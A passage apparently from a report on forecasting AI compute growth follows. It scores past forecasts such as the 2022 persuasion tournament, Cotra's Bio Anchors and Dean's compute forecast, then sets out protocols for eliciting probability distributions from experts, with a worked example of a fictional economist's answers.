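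AI's own contribution to research may account for much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI itself.

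If these estimates are roughly right, compute is not the only limit on research, and a slowdown would delay capabilities by less than the model's strict proportionality implies. It would still delay them, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a shortage of compute would limit how many could work at once. A forecaster can treat the strength of the link between compute and capabilities as uncertain too. For example, halving compute growth might cut the growth of the time horizon by 20% to 50%.

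The faster progress is evidence against the model's date of 2029, but it doesn't test the four-year delay, because the projected slowdown doesn't start until around 2028.

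## How earlier forecasts of AI computing power turned out

Most forecasts of AI compute from 2020 to 2025 were too low, some by a factor of five or more, though several were too high. Evaluating them requires a way to score a probability distribution against what happened, and caution about drawing conclusions from only a few outcomes.

### Scoring a distribution

The simplest check is interval coverage, which is how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges. Ranges given as 80% should contain about eight outcomes in ten. If the outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster would capture five or fewer out of ten only about 3% of the time. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the combined forecast for *What will the most expensive AI training run be* ran from $60 million to $214 million, and the answer, $178 million, fell inside that range. Coverage doesn't measure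 how far outside the range a miss falls, and a narrow range that contains the outcome scores no better than a wide one that does.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, one group had given this a 2.3% chance and another 8.6%, so their scores are −3.8 and −2.5. For a quantity such as compute, the scorer replaces the probability with the height of the probability curve at the outcome.

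The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also improves when a forecast comes close to the outcome. It equals the average distance between the outcome and values drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the score is the size of the error.

The table shows scores for two lognormal forecasts of five-year growth, both with a median of 100×. The spread σ is 0.5 for the narrow forecast and 1.26 for the wide one. If growth is exactly 100×, the narrow forecast's draws lie an average of 0.40 from the outcome on the log scale, and half the average distance between two draws is 0.28. The CRPS is the difference, 0.12.

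| Outcome | Forecast | 80% range | Inside? | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | Narrow | 53× to 190× | Yes | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| 100× | Wide | 20× to 500× | Yes | −1.15 | 0.29 |
| 30× | Narrow | 53× to 190× | No | −3.13 | 0.92 |
| 30× | Wide | 20× to 500× | Yes | −1.61 | 0.72 |

The log score and the CRPS both reward a narrow forecast when it is right and penalise it when it is wrong, but the log score penalises a confident miss much more heavily, falling to minus infinity if the forecaster gave the outcome no chance. The CRPS penalises such misses less and is easier to estimate from a few quantiles, which is all that most forecasters provide. For compute, it should be calculated on the logarithm of growth, as it is here, because otherwise the largest outcomes would dominate any average.

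### Why one boom cannot establish calibration

Scoring related forecasts as if they were independent can make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose someone publishes perfectly calibrated distributions for ten quantities that all depend on AI spending, such as chip sales, power use and the cost of the largest training run, and there is a 20% chance of a boom that would push all ten above their 80% quantiles. If the boom happened, a scorer who treated the outcomes as independent would put the chance of this result at about one in ten million instead of 20%, and would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were very poor.

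Nearly all the forecasts below cover the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their outcomes are correlated. Under the formula for correlated roadmap errors, ten outcomes with an average correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. We can use these forecasts to find mistakes in data and reasoning, but not to tell whether the stated probabilities were right. A good result is also weak evidence of skill, since anyone who always expects fast growth will do well in a boom.

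### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks. They worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the main questions about compute, and five or six of those experts specialised in AI.

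Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' answers with those of Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 modelled when developers could afford enough compute for transformative AI. The table converts both sets of doubling times into yearly growth.

| Quantity | Superforecasters, 2022 | Cotra | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $35 million by 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 | $60 million in 2023 |
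| Growth in that cost afterwards | 1.09× (doubling in 8.4 years) | 1.32× (2.5 years) | 1.9× for leading AI supercomputers |
| Price-performance | 1.18× (doubling in 4.1 years) | 1.32× (2.5 years) | 1.35× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5× (doubling in 1.6 years) | 1.2× to 1.4× (2 to 3.5 years) | 3× |

The superforecasters' growth rates for cost and price-performance together imply that the compute in the largest run would grow about 1.3× a year, whereas Epoch AI has measured growth of 5× a year since 2020. Hadshar inferred the 8.4-year doubling time for cost from the group's medians for 2024 and 2050, so it could also describe a few years of fast growth followed by a long plateau. The forecast would still be wrong in that case, because the cost it implies for 2050, about $300 million, is already out of date.

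By a rough calculation, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP of training would take about 350 million hours of H100 time, with the chips working at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $700 million. Spreading a purchase price of $25,000 per chip over four years, and ignoring electricity and buildings, gives about $250 million. On either measure, training runs had by 2025 reached roughly the level the superforecasters expected for 2050.

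Their range was also too narrow. The median of their 95% quantiles for 2024 was $70 million, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already close to that. A lognormal distribution with a median of $35 million and a 95% quantile of $70 million would give less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cost as high as the $178 million in the Metaculus question. The two questions may not have covered the same year or counted costs in the same way, but no plausible adjustment would explain the fivefold difference between $35 million and $178 million.

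#### Where the errors came from

On the question about chip prices, many participants started from a Wikipedia list that left out the newest AI chips. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. Some of the resulting predictions for 2024 were worse than what chips on sale in 2022 already achieved.

The low forecasts of spending mostly came from multiplying the current cost by a modest factor. Participants noted that the most expensive training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. They also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, and cheaper chips that would let developers do more for the same money. These concerns were reasonable in 2022, but a simple extrapolation would have been more accurate. Training compute was doubling about every six months, and if chip prices halved every 2.5 years, spending had to grow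 about 3× a year to sustain that. Starting from $10 million, that gives roughly $90 million after two years.

The resolution rules also caused confusion. Unreleased models counted, and Cotra thought the largest of these already cost two to eight times as much as the largest published ones. The superforecasters barely mentioned this in their written reasons, and Hadshar could not tell whether they disagreed, overlooked the point or misread the rules. The price question was about the retail price of a widely used processor, but Cotra estimated that large companies pay a third to a half of that.

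Discussion made the experts' forecasts of the cost of the largest run worse. Their forecasts began well above the superforecasters' and fell much of the way towards them, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. According to Hadshar, the experts' final median for 2024 was $60 million, which was still too low but closer than the superforecasters' $35 million. The experts may have deferred to people with better general records on a question where specialist knowledge mattered more, though this is hard to confirm because so few AI specialists took part. On long-run threats to humanity, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

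### What Cotra and Davidson got right and wrong

Cotra's Bio Anchors model multiplied compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 to include AI's own contribution to research. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses that comparison to assess both models.

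| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The first figure in the table is the ratio of the other two in its column. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute. Over five years, the models would underestimate algorithmic progress by a factor of 65 and compute by a factor of less than four.

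Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra's and Davidson's models close on spending and price-performance. Both models left out the growing length of training runs, which has increased the compute used in the largest runs by about 1.4× a year. That omission alone is enough to explain why their forecasts of compute growth were too low by 1.3× a year. The gap is about 1.8× a year if the forecasts are compared with Epoch AI's figure of 5× annual growth for the largest runs.

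Cotra's spending forecast was too high. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, which is 1.4 to 4 times the rough cost of Grok 4. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she had lowered her odds of spending reaching $1 billion on time. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* made a similar mistake about timing. It forecast in 2023 that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model and marked this as a miss a year later, though subsequent events made that verdict out of date.

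On price-performance, Cotra was nearly right about the growth rate but badly wrong about the starting level. Between 2020 and 2022 she raised her estimate for 2025 from 4×10^17 to 3.8×10^18 operations per dollar, a factor of 9.5. She gave three reasons:

- The A100, released in late 2020, offered two to three times as much per dollar as the older chip she had used.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed.
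- Developers had raised the share of a chip's rated speed that they achieved from about a third to about a half.

Together these come to a factor of 6 to 13.5, so the revision came mainly from better information about the chips and prices of the time. Hadshar found that even the higher figure was too low by 2023. Cotra had warned that her hardware numbers were the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not read the chip industry's forecasts or interviewed hardware experts.

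Cotra also said she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 result halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark. Astral Codex Ten cites later research which found that the speed of progress varied tenfold between tasks and was faster on hard ones, which had more room for improvement. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction. The superforecasters used the same kind of data, expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 1.6 years, and were somewhat closer to the actual rate.

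Marius Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of distributions. That criticism has held up well. A distribution wide enough to include progress of 3× a year would have shown that algorithms could change the result more than the hardware inputs Cotra had spent more time on.

Astral Codex Ten also reports that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's figures. This slightly overstates the effect of the growth rates alone, which moved the date from 2040 to late 2034 in Crox's calculation. The rest of the shift came from a new and much less certain estimate of how much research AI could already automate.

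### A forecast of a slowdown

In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in the compute used for deep learning would soon slow, and might already be slowing, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and traffic between thousands of processors was hard to manage. CSET thought it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth.

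Whether this was right depends on which earlier growth rate is used for comparison. By CSET's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3× a year. The compute used in the largest runs since 2020 has grown 5× a year, only slightly slower. But CSET was also responding to a 2018 OpenAI analysis that put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10× a year. Compared with that rate, growth has slowed to about 70% of its earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

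The second comparison shows an overestimate. Someone who extended the 10× annual growth in OpenAI's analysis from 2020 to 2025 would have expected a 100,000-fold increase. Growth of 5× a year produced an increase of about 3,000-fold, so the extrapolation would have been more than 30 times too high. Anyone who dismissed CSET's warning and trusted the older trend would have made a larger error than the superforecasters did on cost.

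CSET gave no date or threshold, so nobody can score the forecast properly. Taking "almost certain" to mean 95%, its log score is −0.05 if the forecast came true and −3.0 if it did not. CSET's reasoning was partly sound, since memory and packaging limited chip production in 2025 and algorithms supplied much of the later progress. It mainly underestimated how much companies would pay. A slowdown in the largest runs may still come, or may already be under way without outsiders knowing, since developers now disclose so little.

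### A forecast of rapid growth

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the computing figures for AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within about two years. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2.25× a year, the combined effect of chips improving 1.35× a year and production growing 1.65× a year. He expected packaging and memory to determine how fast production could grow.

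The first checkpoint has passed. The later figures below are Epoch AI's estimates or follow from them. Dean used nearly the same conversion to H100-equivalents.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20.2 million | 0.9 |
| Added during 2025 | 11 million | About 13.5 million | 0.8 |
| Power use, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 18 gigawatts | 0.8 |
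| Leading laboratory, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) | 0.95 |
| Largest training run, by February 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP (largest known) | 8 |

The chip forecast was very good, but two errors partly cancelled out. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million. He then expected it to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled, so he underestimated growth even though many readers considered his forecast aggressive.

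If additions grow 2.5× in 2026, the stock will end the year near 54 million, compared with the 40 million Dean forecast. It would then pass 100 million around the end of August 2027, four months earlier than he forecast. If additions instead grew only about 1.4× in 2027, his forecast would be almost exact. Revenue is also ahead of his schedule. Dean expected the leading AI company to reach $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion by August, so at least one of them had already passed $50 billion.

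The forecast for training runs missed in the other direction. Dean assumed that the leading company would devote about 40% of its compute to training, and so predicted a run eight times as large as any now known. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but it seems more likely that they spread their compute over many experiments and smaller runs and used more of it to serve customers. On the natural logarithmic scale, the error is 0.12 for the stock of chips and 2.1 for the largest run. Each extra assumption needed to get from chips sold to the quantity being forecast added room for error. Dean published single values rather than ranges, so interval coverage can't be checked.

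### Whether forecasters always expect too little

The persuasion tournament also asked about AI progress more broadly, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated it. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 7.2% and 25%.

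The experts' lead on these benchmarks may reflect optimism about AI more than skill. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. A group that always expects more from AI will be more accurate than others when growth is fast and less accurate in a slump, so results from a single period of fast growth cannot show whether the group was skilled or just optimistic.

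Forecasters do not always expect too little. Epoch AI compared survey forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that the median forecast was mostly close. Participants expected a score of 1.1 on a benchmark of machine-learning research, where the result was 1.13, and 88% on a benchmark of software repairs, where the result was 80.9%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly reports that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

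Forecasters in one project also underestimated the largest AI training run and overestimated the fastest supercomputer. In Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, published in February 2023, the median professional forecaster expected the largest training run of 2025 to use 2.9×10^25 FLOP. Companies had started to compete on training runs, and Grok 4 used 17 times that amount. The same group expected the fastest conventional supercomputer to reach 4.1×10^18 operations a second by 2025. Governments bought such machines on a slow schedule, and the leading one, El Capitan, achieved less than half that speed.

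In the persuasion tournament, the forecasters, who had underestimated AI progress, were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual figure at 0.01 million. Across all the questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

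#### What the misses imply for the next five years

Suppose there is an even chance that forecasters have a lasting bias towards low numbers. Outcomes exceed their median forecast 80% of the time if they have this bias and 50% of the time if they don't. Before any evidence, the chance that the next outcome exceeds the median is 65%. Counting the boom as one observation raises the chance of a bias to 62% and the chance of another high outcome to 68%. Counting it as five independent observations raises them to 91% and 77%. The first calculation is much closer to the truth, so the record justifies only a small correction.

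Today's forecasts also start from different numbers. In 2022 the superforecasters multiplied $10 million by a modest factor, whereas a forecaster now starts with growth of 2.5× a year. That rate already reflects the boom, so raising it to correct for past underestimates would partly count the boom twice. Spending also has less room to grow, since a fivefold increase from today's level would strain companies' finances, unlike a fivefold increase from $10 million. The roadmap committees of 2001 and 2005 raised their clock-speed forecasts after years of fast growth, just as that growth was ending.

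Past underestimates of growth in computing power are still a reason to distrust forecasts that it will stop early. Epoch AI's prediction that lead times would slow investment was also wrong in its first year, at least for OpenAI. It seems sensible to raise the upper quantiles a little, keep the five-year median near 2× a year, and leave the chance of a slowdown at about 25%.

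## Eliciting distributions from experts outside hardware

Most people who need a forecast of AI compute cannot assemble a panel of chip engineers. Engineers may not be the best panel either, because much of the risk of a slowdown is financial, and economists know more about that. The people available are usually AI researchers, economists, policy analysts and trained forecasters. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning what they know into probability distributions.

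| Group | Can judge well | Should take from specialists or data |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How much compute developers want, and how they would adapt to a shortage | Chip sales, prices and factory capacity |
| Economists | Whether lenders and customers will keep paying | The trend in price-performance, the chance of a hardware stall |
| Policy analysts | The chance of export rules, permit delays or limits on construction | How much capacity a rule would remove |
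| Trained forecasters | How often comparable trends break, and whether a set of probabilities is consistent | Nearly all technical inputs |

Panelists from outside hardware should be given last year's chip sales figures so that they don't have to guess them. Several participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament worked from an out-of-date list of chips, and skill with probabilities could not correct that error.

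Few people know both a subject and AI well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls such people necessary for meaningful estimates and suggests human forecasters as a partial substitute. Experts also need more than knowledge of their subject. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, distinguish knowing a subject from adapting that knowledge to new circumstances and from expressing it in numbers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, write that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with the quality of judgements about uncertain facts, and they advise recruiting for diversity instead.

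### Four established protocols

| Protocol | Private estimates | Contact between experts | Group result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield (SHELF) | One round | Discussion with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution | Pressure to agree can hide disagreement |
| Cooke's classical model | One round, plus about ten test questions | None needed | Average weighted by test scores | Good test questions are scarce |
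| Delphi | Several rounds | Anonymous summaries only | Agreement, or an average after a fixed number of rounds | Experts cannot question each other |
| IDEA | Two rounds | Discussion between the rounds | Average of the second estimates | Busy people have to answer twice |

In a SHELF session, each expert writes down a distribution before seeing anyone else's. The facilitator then shows all the curves and leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) found that more than half of the published elicitations for clinical trials used some version of SHELF.

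IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and make private estimates, discuss the results, and revise their estimates in private. The organiser then averages the revised estimates. Hemming's group tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who worked remotely to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than the individual ones, and discussion improved both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same protocol for risks from AI.

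There is little evidence for choosing one protocol over another, and Hanea and colleagues know of no comparison large enough to settle the question. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) found that the SHELF group's result was better than its members' first estimates, but the group had only three members. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that methods that aim for consensus can produce distributions that are too narrow.

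That warning matters a great deal for compute. If half a panel expects a slowdown and half expects the trend to continue, their disagreement is the panel's most useful result, and a negotiated middle estimate would hide it. IDEA therefore seems the best basis for a session on compute, with a few test questions taken from Cooke's method. The SHELF project's free software is useful for fitting and displaying the curves under any protocol.

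### Why stated ranges are too narrow

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, it contains the answer about half the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested whether expertise helps. The study asked 43 information-technology professionals and 92 students at a Californian university the same 40 questions, half about the industry and half about the university, so that each group was expert on one half. On their own subject, people's ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower. The two effects cancelled, so experts were about as overconfident as novices.

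If outcomes follow a bell curve around the expert's median, a 90% range that captures only half of them would have to be 2.4 times as wide to capture 90%. McKenzie's group describes an American manufacturer that sized a new factory using its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

The format of the question can reduce overconfidence somewhat. In IDEA's four-step format, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the chance that the true value lies between the first two. Speirs-Bridge et al. tested this with epidemiologists and ecologists, and ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained the true value 68% of the time. That is still overconfident, but much less so than usual. An organiser who expects the same shortfall could widen each range by a factor of about 1.3 on the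 logarithmic scale and report both the original and widened ranges.

The standard advice is to ask for the extremes before the best estimate, on the theory that people otherwise anchor on their best estimate and adjust too little. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested this theory in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* and found little support for it. People who gave their best estimate last were more accurate by 1.5 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant, and the order made no difference to the calibration of the ranges. Asking for the extremes first is still worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but it can't be relied on to cure overconfidence.

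#### Quantiles or fixed ranges

An organiser can fix the probability and ask for a value ("what multiple has a 10% chance of being too high?") or fix the value and ask for a probability ("what is the chance of less than tenfold growth?"). *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values. However, *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2022) reports ten experiments in which spreading probability over a full set of ranges usually made participants more confident in their best guess, contrary to what the researchers expected. Earlier studies had found that this format produced wider intervals, but Hu and Simmons suspect that people put a little probability in every range just because it is listed.

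Experts' forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether they give probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 34 years away among researchers given fixed years and 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found timelines 57% shorter with fixed probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so a careful session uses both and has each expert reconcile the answers.

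### Growth rates and levels

People also underestimate exponential growth, which is a serious problem when the quantity has been growing 2.5× a year. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 Swiss students that a country had 974 infections and asked them what would happen next, without using calculators.

| How the question described growth | What it asked for | Correct answer | Median answer | Share underestimating growth |
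|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

The students did even worse at estimating the effect of slower growth, which is close to what a compute forecaster has to judge. Cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day would have prevented about 986,000 cases, but the median answer was 8,600. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers, notes that the errors persist among educated people who know about the bias. Experts with a spreadsheet would do better than students without a calculator, but many people answer survey questions from intuition.

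Experts outside hardware may underestimate exponential growth. The remedy is to show them every growth rate in three forms: the level reached by a given date, the doubling time, and the wait until a given level is reached. Numbers may work better than a chart. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) found that people underestimated growth less when they saw past data as raw numbers instead of a graph.

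### The briefing

Each expert receives two pages a few days before the session. The first page defines the quantity, AI computing capacity delivered worldwide in a calendar year, and states the resolution rules. It lists growth of about 2.5× a year since 2024, a surge to roughly 6× in 2023, and a long-run improvement in price-performance of 1.35× a year. It also includes this table, whose last column starts from the $730 billion that the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026 and assumes that chips improve 1.4× a year.

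| Growth per year | Doubling time | Capacity delivered in 2031, relative to 2026 | Years to reach 100× | Spending needed in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 25 months | 5× | 14 | $0.7 trillion |
| 1.6× | 18 months | 10× | 10 | $1.4 trillion |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× | 7 | $4 trillion |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 98× | 5 | $13 trillion |
| 3.3× | 7 months | 390× | 4 | $53 trillion |

The second page gives the best case for each side in about 150 words. The case for a slowdown is that the boom now depends on lenders, that memory and factory capacity are slow to expand, and that the present trend would soon become unaffordable. The case for continuation is that most past forecasts of AI compute were too low, that AI revenue is growing fast, and that the industry expects buyers to spend much more in 2027.

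Experts can anchor on any number in a briefing. Hemming's group included past data only where it was public and a question would have been unclear without it. For compute, leaving past data out would be worse than including it, because experts would anchor on older figures from memory. The organiser can reduce anchoring by showing five growth rates instead of one and leaving out all published forecasts. Half the panel should get the case for a slowdown first, and the other half should get the case for continuation first. If the two halves give clearly different answers, the order of the arguments may have affected them, although with ten people the difference could also be chance.

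### Running the session

Current advice for all the main protocols, according to Hanea and colleagues, is a panel of four to ten. Groups smaller than five are sensitive to one unusual opinion, and beyond twelve each extra person adds little. Inviting two or three more than necessary covers dropouts. The session takes about half a day:

1. **Practice (30 minutes).** Experts give 80% ranges for ten questions with known answers, then see their scores.
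2. **Private estimates (45 minutes).** They answer the main questions alone and write a sentence or two of reasons for each.
3. **Private check (10 minutes each).** The facilitator shows each expert what the answers imply and asks about any that conflict.
4. **Exchange of reasons (60 to 90 minutes).** The group sees all the distributions without names. The facilitator starts with the lowest and highest, and asks what would have to be true for each.
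5. **Private revision (20 minutes).** Everyone answers again, alone. Nobody has to move.

Experts give their first estimates privately so that the most senior or most talkative person in the room doesn't influence them. The discussion is mainly for exchanging evidence and checking whether everyone read the question the same way. In IDEA data, experts tend to stay close to their first estimate unless they hear a good reason to change it, which is roughly what an organiser should want.

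Practice questions should come from neighbouring subjects and include disappointments as well as booms, so that they don't teach people that everything grows faster than expected. For example:

| Practice question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many days did xAI take to build its Colossus data centre? | 122 |
| By what percentage did the cost of solar power systems fall per year in the 2010s? | 15% |
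| How many years passed between the first demonstration of EUV lithography and volume production? | 33 |
| How long did the average US federal environmental review take from 2010 to 2018? | 4.5 years |
| What share of the component cost of AI chips is memory? | 63% |

Someone whose ranges capture only four of the ten answers will probably see the need for wider ranges without being told. The exercise is likely to help only modestly. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, trained business students for under half an hour before a football forecasting contest and found a small reduction in overconfidence.

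### The main questions

The script starts with two definitions. A *downward break* means that the capacity delivered grows by less than 1.6× in at least two calendar years in a row between 2027 and 2031. An *upward break* means that it grows by more than 3.3× in at least two years in a row, with no downward break in the period. The questions are then:

1. "Assume that no hardware stall occurs before the end of 2031. What is the chance of a downward break?"
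2. "Assume that a hardware stall does occur: chip price-performance improves by less than 10% a year for at least three years in a row before the end of 2031. What is the chance of a downward break now?"
3. "Making no assumption about chips, what is the chance of an upward break?"
4. "Assume that a downward break occurs. Think of the capacity delivered in 2031 as a multiple of the capacity delivered in 2026. Which multiple is so low that you see only a one-in-ten chance of a lower one? Which is so high that you see only a one-in-ten chance of a higher one? Which is as likely to be too high as too low?"
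5. "Answer question 4 again, assuming that neither break occurs."
6. "Answer question 4 again, assuming that an upward break occurs."
7. "Now make no assumptions at all. What is the chance that the multiple is below 10? Below 30? Above 390?"
8. "What evidence in the next year would most raise your estimates, and what would most lower them?"

After an expert gives each multiple, the facilitator or the form shows the yearly growth, doubling time and spending it implies. An expert who answers 12.5× for "the current trend" has multiplied 2.5 by five instead of compounding it, and will notice the mistake on seeing these figures.

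Questions 1 and 2 let specialists estimate the chance of a hardware stall while the panel judges how buyers would react to one. Asking separately about the chance of a break and the growth after it prevents a common misreading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides an example from a different question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. A reader who sees only "median 2050" might take that as an even chance by 2050, but the two answers together imply a chance of about 40%, half of 80%.

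Some experts dislike fixed odds such as one in ten. They can instead give a plausible low and high and then state their confidence in that range, as in the four-step format. A lognormal fitted to that range has a spread of ln(high/low)/(2z), where z is 1.28 for 80% confidence, 1.04 for 70% and 0.84 for 60%.

### From one expert's answers to a distribution

Ana, a fictional economist, puts the chance of a downward break at 27% without a hardware stall and 57% with one. If the chance of a stall by 2031 is 10%, as estimated earlier, her overall chance of a downward break is 0.9 × 27% + 0.1 × 57%, or 30%. She puts the chance of an upward break at 5%, which leaves 65% for neither.

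| Scenario | Chance | One in ten lower | Median | One in ten higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward break | 30% | 3× | 8× | 25× |
| Neither | 65% | 35× | 70× | 140× |
| Upward break | 5% | 120× | 250× | 600× |

The facilitator fits a lognormal to each row, using Ana's median and the formula for the spread. The three spreads are 0.83, 0.54 and 0.63. The facilitator then weights the curves by their chances to form a mixture, and can compare what it implies with Ana's direct answers to question 7.

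| Growth by 2031 | Ana's direct answer | Implied by her scenarios | Implied after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10× | 5% | 18% | 12% |
| Below 30× | 10% | 32% | 29% |
| Above 390× | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Ana's answers conflict because she gives a 30% chance to a break that would nearly always keep growth below 30×, but only a 10% chance to growth below 30×. The facilitator shows her both figures and asks which is closer to what she believes, without suggesting an answer. Ana says she had pictured the trend continuing when she answered question 7, and she stands by the 30%. But she rereads the definition and sees that a downward break can be as short as two years, whereas she had assumed five slow years when she gave her median of 8×. Two years at 1.4× and three at 2.5× would give 31×. She raises her median for a downward break to 12×, with a range from 4× to 35×.

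#### Checking that the tails are meant

Ana gave 5% each to an upward break, growth below 10× and growth above 390×. Many people write 5% for anything they consider unlikely, so the facilitator needs to find out whether she meant it, using three checks that take a few minutes each.

The simplest check is to move the threshold. If Ana also gives 5% for growth below 5× and 5% for growth below 20×, her 5% doesn't reflect a real estimate. The facilitator can also ask for a dated scenario that says who stops paying, or who starts paying more, and in which year. Experts may want to lower their figure if they can't think of a scenario, or raise it if they quickly think of three.

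For the last check, Ana chooses between winning a prize if an upward break occurs and winning it if she draws the one red ball from a bag of 20. She prefers to bet on the break, so her real probability is above 5%. With two red balls in the bag, she prefers the draw, so it is below 10%. She settles on 8%, explaining that another product could set off a rush like that of 2023. For growth above 390×, her scenarios imply 2%, but her direct answer was 5%. After looking at the $53 trillion in the briefing, she decides that 2% is right and that 5% was a reflex.

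With σ recalculated for the revised range, the chance that growth is below x is now

F(x) = 0.30 × Φ((ln x − ln 12)/0.85) + 0.62 × Φ((ln x − ln 70)/0.54) + 0.08 × Φ((ln x − ln 250)/0.63)

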